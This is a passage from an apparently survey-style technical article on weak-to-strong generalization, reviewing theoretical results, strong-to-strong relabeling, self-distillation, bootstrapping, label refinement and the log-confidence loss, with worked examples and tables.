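In simulations with 50 true labels, accuracy climbed gradually as the number of weak labels grew, rather than jumping from 50% to 100%. Wu and Sahai also expect students to imitate their supervisors in some conditions that the theorem excludes, such as when weak labels far outnumber features. Another is when the pattern the supervisor learned is moderately prominent in the student's features, which is the linear counterpart of a salient mistake.

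### Limits on training time and data

In this model, more weak labels help, at least within the range the theorem covers. Other linear models reproduce the opposite pattern, in which a student improves and then declines.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student that learns different patterns at different speeds. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern, where ψ measures how strongly the pattern appears in its features. For example, if one pattern has ψ = 1 and another has ψ = 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the stronger pattern and 5% of the weaker one at time 5, and at least 99% of both by time 500. If the true signal is in the stronger pattern and the supervisor's errors are in the weaker one, stopping at time 5 removes most of the errors.

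This gives salience an exact meaning, at least for such networks, because researchers can calculate ψ before training on weak labels. It also limits how much early stopping can help. With the target scaled to size 1, the student's error is at least the square of its supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Oliveira and Paquette show that well-timed stopping achieves an improvement of this order for simple targets, using an approximation that closely matches their simulations. A student that trains indefinitely ends up with the supervisor's error, and no stopping time restores parts of the target that the supervisor never learned.

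Limiting the number of weak labels can have the same effect as limiting training time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the supervisor and student the same features and training rule, and train both until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor, because with fewer labels than features it can recover only part of the supervisor's solution, and under suitable conditions it loses more of the noise than of the signal. Once there are at least as many labels as features, it copies the supervisor exactly. The student's advantage also requires some features to vary more than others, because otherwise it would lose signal and noise at the same rate.

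In this result, a student beats its supervisor even though the two are identical learners, so the same outcome in the experiments is weaker evidence that the student has a better prior. Zeinalpour and Najafi also point to distillation experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually drove the student's advantage toward zero, even with a large capability gap.

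Some of the student's errors remain however much data it trains on. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student inherits the supervisor's error one-to-one in the directions it learns, and filters out noise only in the directions it doesn't learn. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove that, for one class of models, a student matching a biased teacher's outputs keeps a constant error however many labels it gets. To fix this, they have the teacher estimate the errors in the student's current predictions, so that the student can correct them step by step.

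### Pretraining as a head start

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) centers on the process of pretraining, which none of these linear models includes. The student is a single artificial neuron that must find a hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. The true answer is a nonlinear function of how far the input lies along that direction. The supervisor is a neuron pointing in a somewhat wrong direction.

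Yao and colleagues choose functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts far from the right direction gets almost no information about how to improve its direction. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to the target, with a typical correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. They adapt an earlier result to show that such a student makes essentially no progress when the number of training examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, even if every label is correct.

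Pretraining, in this model, means finding the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the target, the student starts inside a region around the truth where the weak labels mostly push it the right way. The main theorem bounds its expected squared distance from the target after T steps, up to a term that vanishes in high dimensions:

distance² ≤ (1 − c)^T × D₀ + [1 − (1 − c)^T] × D∞

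D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, c is a small constant, and D∞ is a lower limit that depends on training noise and the supervisor's bias. The bound therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off.

The theorem proves less than the paper's framing suggests. It guarantees that the student stays within the region, but doesn't compare the student directly with the supervisor. By the paper's own inequality, a supervisor inside the region must be closer to the truth than D∞, because the gradient of the weak-label loss is zero at the supervisor's position. So the bound shows an improvement only over supervisors outside the region. The guaranteed region also extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the target for the three functions worked out in the paper, although in simulations it extended to roughly 50 degrees.

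The same paper reports an unusually large experiment on real language models. Each student was a linear head trained on one of 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B or 317 from that of OLMo-7B. One-billion-parameter models from the same families supplied the weak labels, which marked the responses that were more helpful or more harmless. Students built on the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Student accuracy rose with further pretraining and then leveled off.

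Checkpoints on which a linear probe was more accurate also produced better students. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy and predicted it better than pretraining loss did. This fits the salience account. However, the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations, so the evidence is less independent than it seems. The results also fit both the starting-point theory and Wu and Sahai's, since pretraining presumably improves the features too.

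### Features that pretraining has roughly located

Awano and Suzuki also start from a pretrained student, but theirs has learned many tasks. The true reward is a sum with one term per task, and each term depends on a single hidden direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace without identifying the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that specializes in one of the tasks.

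The theorems cover a modified training procedure in which the strong model generates inputs that lie mostly in the subspace for the target task, the supervisor scores them, and the strong model learns from a nonlinear transformation of those scores. The main theorem is that the strong model finds the target direction after about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace. This count does not depend on the dimension of the full input space, so pretraining helps by making the search much smaller. A further result is that the strong model keeps its features for other tasks, provided that those tasks occupy enough of the network relative to their weight in the reward.

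In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, neurons with a good enough start reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction within 10,000 steps, and the features for another task stayed intact. Ordinary finetuning on the true reward had not converged after 20 million steps, and it had pulled the other task's neurons toward the target. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weak labels, because the student finetuned on the true reward received inputs from the whole space and untransformed labels. Its disadvantage comes from the training procedure, not from having better labels.

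The theorem also doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task. It assumes that the supervisor is already nearly right, and it guarantees the student's alignment only to within the supervisor's level of error. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target task while keeping abilities that the specialized supervisor never had. This combination is useful, but PGR doesn't measure it.

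### Three meanings of inductive bias

The theories agree that the student needs some advantage built in before it sees a weak label, but disagree about what it is:

| Theory | Inductive bias | When weak labels suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | The set of functions the student can express | The set contains the truth and excludes part of the supervisor's error |
| Wu and Sahai | How strongly the student's features favor the truth | The weak labels are numerous enough, even if each is barely better than chance |
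| Yao and colleagues | The weights from which finetuning starts | The start is close to the truth and the supervisor's bias is small |
| Awano and Suzuki | The subspaces that pretraining has found for each task | The supervisor is already accurate on the target task |

The theorems disagree most about very weak supervisors. In Wu and Sahai's model, enough labels from a nearly random supervisor lead to perfect accuracy. In the two 2026 models of pretraining, the supervisor's error restricts what the theorem can guarantee, no matter how many labels there are. The experiments by Burns and colleagues look more like the pretraining models, since PGR on language tasks rose with the size of the supervisor. But they don't refute Wu and Sahai's result, which concerns a limit that no real dataset reaches. Wu and Sahai note that Somerstep and colleagues, who model the task as a latent concept, conclude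 that naive finetuning on weak labels tends not to work.

These theoretical settings are all far from finetuning a language model. Charikar and colleagues assume squared loss, exact minimization and a fixed representation, none of which holds in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues. Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features and a true label that depends on only one of them. Yao and colleagues use a single neuron as the student model, and Awano and Suzuki analyze only the first layer of a two-layer network. A transformer's representation changes during training, and nobody has derived its preference for true answers from its pretraining.

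Every one of these theorems assumes a favorable bias, meaning that the truth is easier for the student to express, more prominent in its features or closer to its starting point than the supervisor's mistakes are. Whether that holds for a given model and task has to be tested. The theory comes closest to practice for linear probes, because they leave the representation fixed.

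## Training a fresh copy on the strong model's own predictions

The most direct way to lean on a strong model's prior is to let the model correct its own training data. A student that beats its supervisor has better answers than the weak labels it learned from, so a developer can swap the labels for the student's answers and start again. EleutherAI calls this strong-to-strong training:

1. Finetune the strong model on the weak labels, as in plain weak-to-strong training.
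2. Run the finished student over the same training items and record its predictions.
3. Finetune a fresh copy of the pretrained strong model on those predictions.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new student.

The fresh copy starts from the pretrained weights, so it can learn the supervisor's mistakes only from the new labels. Replacing the weak labels with the strong model's predictions makes sense only if those predictions are more accurate on the training items. EleutherAI could check this because it had the true labels, but a developer without them could not.

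EleutherAI had two reasons to expect a gain. First, training on the student's labels limits the harm from overfitting. If the weak supervisor is right on 60% of items and the student on 70%, a fresh copy that imitates the student's labels perfectly is still right on 70%, whereas a student that imitates the weak labels perfectly falls back to 60%. Second, each fresh copy starts from the strong model's prior, and the labels it trains on are already closer to that prior than the weak labels were.

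The team relabeled the training set twice. Across the 21 informative datasets, performance did not consistently improve on the original student.

Two details of the setup may have made a gain harder to see. With the log-confidence loss, half of the original student's training target already came from its own predictions. The student also labeled items it had seen up to three times in training. Goel and colleagues found that students revert to their initial leanings less often on training items than on new ones, so the relabeling may have changed fewer labels than the student's test score would suggest.

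More fundamentally, the cap limits the damage but doesn't guarantee any improvement. To improve, the fresh copy has to depart from its labels where they are wrong, as the original student did. The original student had trouble imitating a small, unfamiliar model. The fresh copy's teacher has the same architecture and pretraining as the copy, so its mistakes should be much easier to imitate, and some of them are mistakes the strong model would make on its own.

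### When a second round changes nothing

Two short derivations show what relabeling can and can't do. Both are illustrations, since neither describes the finetuning of a real language model.

Suppose first that training is an exact projection onto a fixed convex set of functions, as in the misfit theorem. Let W be the weak supervisor and Π(W) the function in the set closest to W. The original student is then S = Π(W).

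In the next round the labels come from S. Since S is itself in the set, the closest available function to S is S, at a distance of zero:

Π(Π(W)) = Π(W)

The fresh copy is identical to the original student, and so is every later copy. All the improvement happened in the first round.

Soft labels and cross-entropy lead to the same conclusion. A fresh copy can match the original student's predictions exactly, since the original student's weights already produce them. Any difference between the two must therefore come from training that stops short of the best fit because of limited time, limited data or regularization.

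### When each round changes the balance

Ridge regression is a simple case of training that stops short of fitting its labels exactly. The student is a weighted sum of fixed features, and its training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of c times the sum of the squared weights. We can rotate the features into directions that are uncorrelated across the training items, called eigendirections. Each has a size d, which measures how much the items vary along it.

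Let z be the component of the labels along one eigendirection, and f the student's prediction there. When d is small, the student needs a large weight to produce a given output, so the penalty on f is cf²/d. The student minimizes

(z − f)² + cf²/d,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = z × d/(d + c).

Each round of training multiplies the component by d/(d + c). In the table, c = 1 and the two directions have sizes 10 and 1. Three rounds correspond to EleutherAI's original student and its two successors. The last two columns give the student's squared error when the truth has a component of 1 along one direction and the supervisor's error has a component of 1 along the other. The weak labels have a squared error of 1.

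| Rounds | Size 10 keeps | Size 1 keeps | Error if the truth is in the large direction | Error if the truth is in the small direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 50% | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 82.6% | 25% | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 75.1% | 12.5% | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 38.6% | 0.1% | 0.38 | 1.15 |

When the truth lies in the large direction, relabeling removes the supervisor's error faster than it shrinks the truth. The squared error falls for three rounds, then rises because little of the supervisor's error is left to remove while the truth keeps shrinking. When the truth lies in the small direction, the student is worse than its labels from the start, and relabeling makes it even worse.

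AUC depends only on ranking, so shrinking everything equally would not have hurt EleutherAI's scores. Ranking depends on the balance between the two directions, which shifts toward the larger one by a factor of 1.8 each round. If the supervisor's errors had mostly been in small directions and regularization had been strong, AUC should have kept improving. The lack of a consistent gain suggests that one of these conditions failed. Training may have been close to an exact fit. With c = 0.01, for example, the two directions keep 99.7% and 97.1% after three rounds, so almost nothing changes. Or the errors may have been about as prominent in the strong model's features as the truth was, at least on some datasets.

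The same arithmetic explains EleutherAI's warning that after many rounds the student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. Suppose the size-10 direction tracks the length of an answer and the size-1 direction tracks its correctness, and that the weak labels give length only 1% as much weight as correctness. After eight rounds, length has more weight than correctness. The weak labels provide information about the task only at the beginning, so nothing in the later rounds corrects the drift.

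### Random errors and shared errors

Researchers had studied this loop before weak-to-strong generalization had a name. They call it self-distillation because the teacher and student are the same kind of model. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) proved a more general version of the ridge result in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They fix how closely each model must fit its labels instead of fixing c. The labels shrink every round until predicting zero everywhere fits them closely enough, and the model collapses to that solution.

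They also tested the idea on image classifiers, running more than ten rounds on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Test accuracy rose at first and later fell. The original labels were correct, so there were no supervisor mistakes to fix, and the early gain came from less overfitting to the training set.

According to Mobahi and colleagues, self-distillation differs from early stopping. In the ridge example, a single round favors the large direction by at most 10 to 1, however strong the penalty, but four rounds at c = 1 favor it by 10.9 to 1. So the fact that weight decay and dropout did not help OpenAI's students did not by itself rule out a gain from relabeling.

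*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes a student with more features than training examples. In each round, the previous model labels new inputs, and a new student trains on those labels. The student can recover only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the span of those inputs. A direction in which inputs vary a lot is nearly always in that span, but some of the random noise in the teacher's weights lies outside it and is lost.

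With twice as many features as examples, each round of relabeling halves the noise that came from the original labels, so only an eighth of it is left after three rounds. If the true signal lies along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others, about 85% of the signal remains after the original fit and those three rounds. The total error again falls and then rises as rounds are added, so there is a best number of rounds.

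However, this mechanism needs new inputs, and strong-to-strong training reuses the same ones. The teacher's weights already lie in the span of those inputs, so a student that fits the teacher's labels exactly is a copy of the teacher. Wu and colleagues also show that training on the teacher's labels changes nothing when there are at least as many examples as features.

An even greater difference is that *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) assumes random label noise, while a weak supervisor tends to make the same mistake on similar items. The paper describes self-distillation as averaging labels among examples with similar features, and identifies how many rounds a student needs to reach perfect accuracy under certain kinds of label corruption. Averaging works well if a wrong label has mostly correct neighbors, but it reproduces a mistake that the neighbors share. Even with random noise,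 a second round may have little left to correct, since plain training alone averaged the noise out in the simulated-error experiment by Burns and colleagues.

Mixing the original labels back in can change the outcome. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) studies ridge regression in which each new student trains on a weighted combination of its teacher's predictions and the original labels. With the best choice of weights, more rounds never hurt, because the weights can be set so that an extra round has no effect. In favorable cases, the error falls by a factor proportional to the number of independent directions in the data. The proof of this reduction requires the truth to lie exactly along the direction in which the data vary most, which is an extreme case of the strong model's favorable prior. On real regression tasks, the method reduced squared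 error by up to 47%.

Pareek and colleagues tune those weights for accuracy on validation data. In weak-to-strong training, the validation labels also come from the supervisor, so this tuning would favor students that reproduce the supervisor's systematic errors.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Bootstrapping differs from strong-to-strong training in that each round trains a larger model instead of a fresh copy of the same one. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, until the chain reaches the strongest model. Alignment researchers have long hoped that people could use this idea to align a slightly superhuman model and have it help align its successor.

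Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, using chains with two intermediate model sizes. PGR was higher than when they trained the largest student directly, especially for the larger students. As the gap between supervisor and student grew, accuracy leveled off under direct training but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

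Their explanation is that several small steps should beat one big one where PGR falls as the gap grows, which happened only in chess.

That explanation seems incomplete. For example, a reward-modeling supervisor might have 60% accuracy, and three successively larger students might have ceilings of 64%, 68% and 72%. If every step recovered 10% of its own gap, the last student would reach 62.2%, compared with 61.2% from direct training, and PGR would nearly double, from 0.10 to 0.19. The lack of any improvement suggests that the later steps recover less than 10% of their gaps. One possible reason is that an intermediate model trained on weak labels is a worse teacher than an equally accurate model trained on true labels, because it passes on the original supervisor's errors in a form that is easier for the next model to copy.

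More recent results on chess also show small gains from chaining alone. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and worked up to one with 14 billion, with and without a filter that keeps only the weak labels most likely to be correct:

| Training of the 14B student | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly on the 0.6B model's labels | 38.1% |
| Through a chain | 39.1% |
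| Directly, with filtered labels | 44.1% |
| Through a chain, with filtered labels at each step | 48.2% |
| On true labels | 40.0% |

The chain added 1 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. Removing errors at each step evidently matters, since otherwise the next model learns them. But the filter is a network trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the filtered chain depends on true labels, which plain bootstrapping does not use.

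*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) also reports that an intermediate model improved generalization when Mistral-7B was the final student. So bootstrapping sometimes helps, but it is an indirect way to use the strong model's prior, since most of the steps rely on the priors of weaker models.

### Letting the weak supervisor choose

Another way to keep relabeling from drifting is to consult the supervisor again in every round. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, do this for tasks in which the model writes a full answer, such as solving a math problem or writing a database query. Their method works as follows:

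1. Split the training set into halves and finetune one copy of the strong model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Show the weak supervisor the existing answer and the new one, and ask which is better.
4. Replace the existing answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Finetune the original pretrained model on the updated dataset, and repeat.

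In EleutherAI's setup, the model labels the same examples it was trained on, so it tends to repeat the mistakes it learned from them. Ye and colleagues address this by splitting the data so that the model labels only examples it wasn't trained on.

They also tried the method without step 3, replacing the same share of answers in each round but using no feedback. The models got worse on all the tasks. The researchers suggest the cause was model collapse, in which models trained on uncurated model output gradually lose what the original data contained. This experiment is the closest available test of strong-to-strong training on written answers, and its result is more negative than EleutherAI's.

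The same loop helped when it used the supervisor's comparisons. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on grade-school math problems, and accuracy over four rounds was 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9%. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairwise comparisons, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1% over the same number of rounds. The loop's gains are modest, but the contrast with unsupervised replacement is informative because the comparisons came from a finetuned version of the same small model that wrote the flawed answers.

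A supervisor can help in this way because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. On questions where exactly one of the two answers is right, a supervisor that picks the right one 65% of the time produces labels that are 65% correct. The data improves only if the supervisor is right more often than the existing labels on these questions. If the existing labels were already 70% correct, this supervisor would make them worse, although Ye and colleagues state that the data improves as long as the supervisor chooses better than chance.

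The same method also worked when people provided the supervision. Ye and colleagues hired workers to write answers to 1,000 instructions, spending a minute or two on each, and to compare answers, spending under a minute on each comparison. Over two rounds, the method improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than DPO did. For more than 20% of the questions, the workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. They chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so further rounds may eventually stop helping.

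### Refining labels by prompting

All of these methods relabel the data with a model that has already trained on weak labels. A developer can instead ask the strong model before any finetuning, and use the weak labels only to show it what the task is. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, put several weakly labeled examples into the strong model's prompt, followed by a new question, and record its answer. They repeat this for the rest of the training questions and then finetune the strong model on the answers. (Other methods repeat this kind of few-shot labeling with no supervisor at all.)

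One task is to teach a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answers in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, after seeing other pirate answers in its prompt, also answers in pirate style but correctly names Paul Newman. It picked up the style from the weak examples while relying on its own knowledge for the facts.

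The accompanying theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas or tasks:

p(y | x) = Σₖ αₖ p(y | x, k)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and αₖ is the weight the model gives concept k by default. The weak model uses the right concept, k*, but applies it badly, either with added noise or with a somewhat wrong rule. Examples in the prompt shift the weights toward the concepts that best explain them, as evidence shifts a Bayesian learner's odds. The strong model then answers using its own version of the chosen concept, without the weak model's errors.

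For linear concepts, Somerstep and colleagues bound the error of a student trained on n refined labels, each produced with m examples in the prompt. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

C/n + Σ (αₖ/αₖ*) × e^(−ρm),

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts, and C depends on the number of input dimensions and the noise in the strong model's answers. The rate ρ measures how informative each weak example is. When the weak model has a somewhat wrong rule, ρ is proportional to the square of that rule's overlap with the true one, so a supervisor with half the overlap needs four times as many examples in the prompt. Weak labels can therefore be poor and still identify the task, as long as the prompt holds enough of them.

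The proof assumes that the weak model's rule has no overlap with any of the wrong concepts, meaning that its mistakes never resemble anything else the strong model can do. If the strong model had a concept for answering as a small model would, the examples could select that concept, and a longer prompt would make the choice more certain. This is the usual assumption of a favorable prior, applied to what the model infers from a prompt.

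In the persona experiments, finetuning the strong model directly on weak answers made its content much worse than before any finetuning, while finetuning on refined answers kept the content close to the original level or above it. The table compares refinement with bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo. The final student is GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored the answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

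| Weak model | Refinement: content | Refinement: style | Bootstrapping: content | Bootstrapping: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 | 7.99 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 | 7.70 | 5.29 | 8.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 | 7.85 | 3.12 | 7.87 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 | 5.70 | 2.88 | 4.49 |

Refinement lost a little style with three of the four supervisors but kept far more of the content. It lost more style on a second set of questions, from AlpacaEval. But the persona task suits the method unusually well because style and factual accuracy are separate there. The strong model learns the style from the weak model and can already answer accurately.

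Mathematics is a harder test because the weak examples and the strong model's ability concern the same skill. Refined labels improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on both grade-school and competition problems, while weak labels often made it worse than before finetuning. For GPT-4o-mini, refined labels beat weak ones but improved only slightly on the model without finetuning. Somerstep and colleagues argue that the comparison with the model before finetuning is the one that matters, and that beating only the supervisor doesn't show much.

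### The error that refined labels keep

A follow-up paper asks whether refinement is the best anyone could do with the same information. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that within a general version of the mixture model it is not. Refined labels come from the distribution

Σₖ q̂(k | x) × p(y | x, k),

where q̂(k | x) is the weight that the strong model gives concept k after reading the prompt. These weights are generally wrong, because a finite set of flawed examples rarely rules out the other concepts completely. If the model ends up 95% sure that it should talk like a pirate, about 5% of the refined answers come from another persona. Ten times as many refined labels would give a more precise picture of the same mixture.

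This is compatible with the earlier bound. The term that depends on the prompt vanishes as the prompt gets longer, but if the prompt length is fixed, it stays the same no matter how many labels the strong model refines. Training directly on weak labels also leaves a permanent error in this framework, because the weak labels and the strong model's default behavior are both biased, and averaging them does not generally cancel the biases.

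The proposed remedy is to estimate the concepts explicitly. A developer would fit one mixture of concepts to the strong model's outputs and another to the weak model's, then match each weak concept to the most similar strong one. The final model uses the weak model's proportions of concepts and the strong model's way of carrying out each one. Its error goes to zero as both datasets grow, if the data determine the mixtures uniquely and each weak concept is clearly closer to its strong counterpart than to any other strong concept.

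The researchers call the procedure idealized and doubt it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tested a simple version on the persona task by sorting GPT-4o-mini's outputs into clusters and finetuning on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, while refinement transferred it only in part. However, pirate talk is easy to separate from ordinary prose. The tasks EleutherAI used have yes-or-no labels, which carry at most one bit each, so the labels alone would give a clustering algorithm almost no information.

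## Mixing the model's own predictions into the loss

With the log-confidence loss, the student trains at every step toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer. Strong-to-strong training, by contrast, turns a student's predictions into labels only after that student has finished training. Burns and colleagues introduced the log-confidence loss as an "auxiliary confidence loss", and it gave them their best results on language tasks.

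Let y be the weak label and f the student's prediction. The hardened prediction h is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The training target is

target = (1 − α) × y + α × h,

and the loss is the cross-entropy between f and this target. The weight α sets how much the student listens to itself. At α = 0 this is plain weak-to-strong training, and at α = 1 the weak labels have no influence at all. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the same loss has a second form:

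(1 − α) × CE(f, y) + α × CE(f, h),

where CE is the cross-entropy. The second term is smallest when the student is certain of whatever it already believes, which explains the word "confidence" in the name.

The idea is older than weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues relate it to a 2014 method by Reed and colleagues for training on noisy labels, and to entropy minimization, a standard technique for partly labeled datasets.

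### A worked example

If α and the threshold are both 0.5 and the weak label is 0.4, the label slightly favors "no". A student prediction above 0.5 is hardened to 1, so its target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The log-confidence loss therefore pulls a student at 0.8 down only to 0.7, and pushes a student at 0.55 up to 0.7. The ordinary loss would pull both to 0.4 and reverse their answers. If the right answer is "yes", the log-confidence loss keeps both answers correct despite the wrong label.

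The same arithmetic can also preserve the student's mistakes. Suppose the right answer is "no", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 while the student gives it 0.9. The target is now 0.55, so the student becomes less certain but still answers "yes", whereas the ordinary loss would have corrected it. The loss has no information about which of the two is right, so it helps only if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor.

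With the threshold at 0.5, a weak label can't directly reverse the student's answer on an item once α reaches 0.5, because a student that answers "yes" always has a target of at least α. Weak labels can then change an answer only indirectly, through what the student learns from other items. When α is below 0.5, a weak label can still reverse the answer directly. At α = 0.25, for example, any weak label under 1/3 reverses a "yes".

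An untrained student's answers carry little information about the task, so Burns and colleagues start α, the weight on those answers, at 0 and raise it linearly over the first 20% of training. It ends at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore learns mostly from the weak labels at first.

### Why the threshold moves

With a fixed threshold, a student that leans toward "yes" can end up answering "yes" to everything. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for correct answers and 0.6 for incorrect ones. It ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 hardens every prediction to 1, and training then pushes up its predictions for the incorrect answers too.

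Burns and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions lie above it. In the example, this hardens the 0.9s to 1 and the 0.6s to 0 if the batch contains equal numbers of each. EleutherAI's training code processed one item at a time, so the team instead used the median of the student's latest 32 predictions as the threshold.

The rule assumes that the classes are balanced. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class proportions from the weak model's predictions. Even with balanced data the rule is slightly wrong, since a random batch of 32 items rarely contains exactly 16 of each class. On average, it would harden about two predictions per batch the wrong way, even for a student with a perfect ranking. In most of OpenAI's experiments the moving threshold made little difference, but in a few it improved results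 significantly.

### Results on OpenAI's models

The loss raised median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues reported that when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 with this loss, the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

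Overtuning probably doesn't explain a gain this large, because the team chose its training settings on smaller models and a subset of eight datasets. However, smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

As the method intends, the students also agreed with their supervisors less, and Burns and colleagues found that most of the drop came from items the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The students also overfit less to the weak labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using true labels instead of weak ones to choose the stopping point added about 15 points of PGR under plain training,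 but only about 5 with the log-confidence loss.

Finetuning with this loss also generally beat prompting with five weakly labeled examples.

The gain nearly disappeared when the supervisor was trivial to copy. On tasks where every prompt stated the weak label as somebody's opinion, average PGR with the loss was 0.046, barely above plain training, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. If a student learns to copy the opinion early in training, its hardened predictions are identical to the rounded weak labels, so mixing the two adds no information. A few tasks still showed a real improvement, so some students' predictions evidently continued to differ from the weak labels.

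### A test at smaller scale

EleutherAI found that the log-confidence loss, with α at 0.5, did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of its 21 informative datasets.

If the loss made no difference, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But that count ignores the size of the wins and defeats, so EleutherAI used two tests that include it. A paired t-test, which tests the average difference, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the loss had no real benefit, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The five defeats must therefore have been fairly large compared with the typical win. EleutherAI concluded that there is only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

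This is consistent with OpenAI's results. EleutherAI estimates that an 8-billion-parameter student corresponds to roughly 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and Burns and colleagues also saw little effect in that range. The estimate is rough because it assumes that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training data grows in proportion to model size.

### Two ways to vary the loss

EleutherAI also tried a version that uses the student's prediction as it is, without hardening it. The loss becomes

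(1 − α) × CE(f, y) + α × H(f), where H(f) = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f).

H is the entropy of the prediction. It is highest when the prediction is 0.5 and zero when the prediction is 0 or 1, so the second term penalizes uncertain predictions.

The other variant, the confidence-window loss, uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips every item on which the student is already confident. The student trains only on items where

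|f − 1/2| ≤ c.

EleutherAI set the cutoff c to the median confidence of the weak labels. Neither variant was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

The earlier example shows how differently these losses behave. The table gives the value toward which each would move a student that trained on this one item alone, with a weak label of 0.4 and α = 0.5:

| Loss | Student at 0.8 | Student at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
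| Cross-entropy | Down to 0.4 | Down to 0.4 |
| Log-confidence | Down to 0.7 | Up to 0.7 |
| Entropy penalty | Down to 0.18 | Down to 0.18 |
| Confidence window, c = 0.2 | No change | Down to 0.4 |

The entropy penalty makes the student more certain of the supervisor's answer rather than its own. At α = 0.5, this holds for any weak label, because the penalty is never strong enough to keep the student's prediction on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. The penalty does slow the prediction's fall from 0.8, which may help when training is short. The confidence window fully preserves the student's strong predictions, including wrong ones, and the supervisor's labels determine the rest.

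Burns and colleagues had similar results with two penalties on the student's uncertainty, an entropy penalty and a squared version of it. Both helped in early experiments with linear probes, but in finetuning they generally did worse than the log-confidence loss. They also tried a product loss, whose target multiplies the student's probability for each answer by the supervisor's and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a weak label of 0.4, the student at 0.8 gets a target of 0.73, and the student at 0.55 gets 0.45. Each step moves the student toward the answer the supervisor favors, so a confident student takes longer to switch but eventually does. This loss beat plain training on two language tasks, though by less than the log-confidence loss did. It needs no threshold, so it might suit tasks with written answers.

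### Measuring the distance from the weak labels differently

A separate line of work leaves the student's own predictions out of the target and changes how the loss measures the student's distance from the weak label. Ordinary cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the KL divergence

KL(y ‖ f) = y log(y/f) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − f)).

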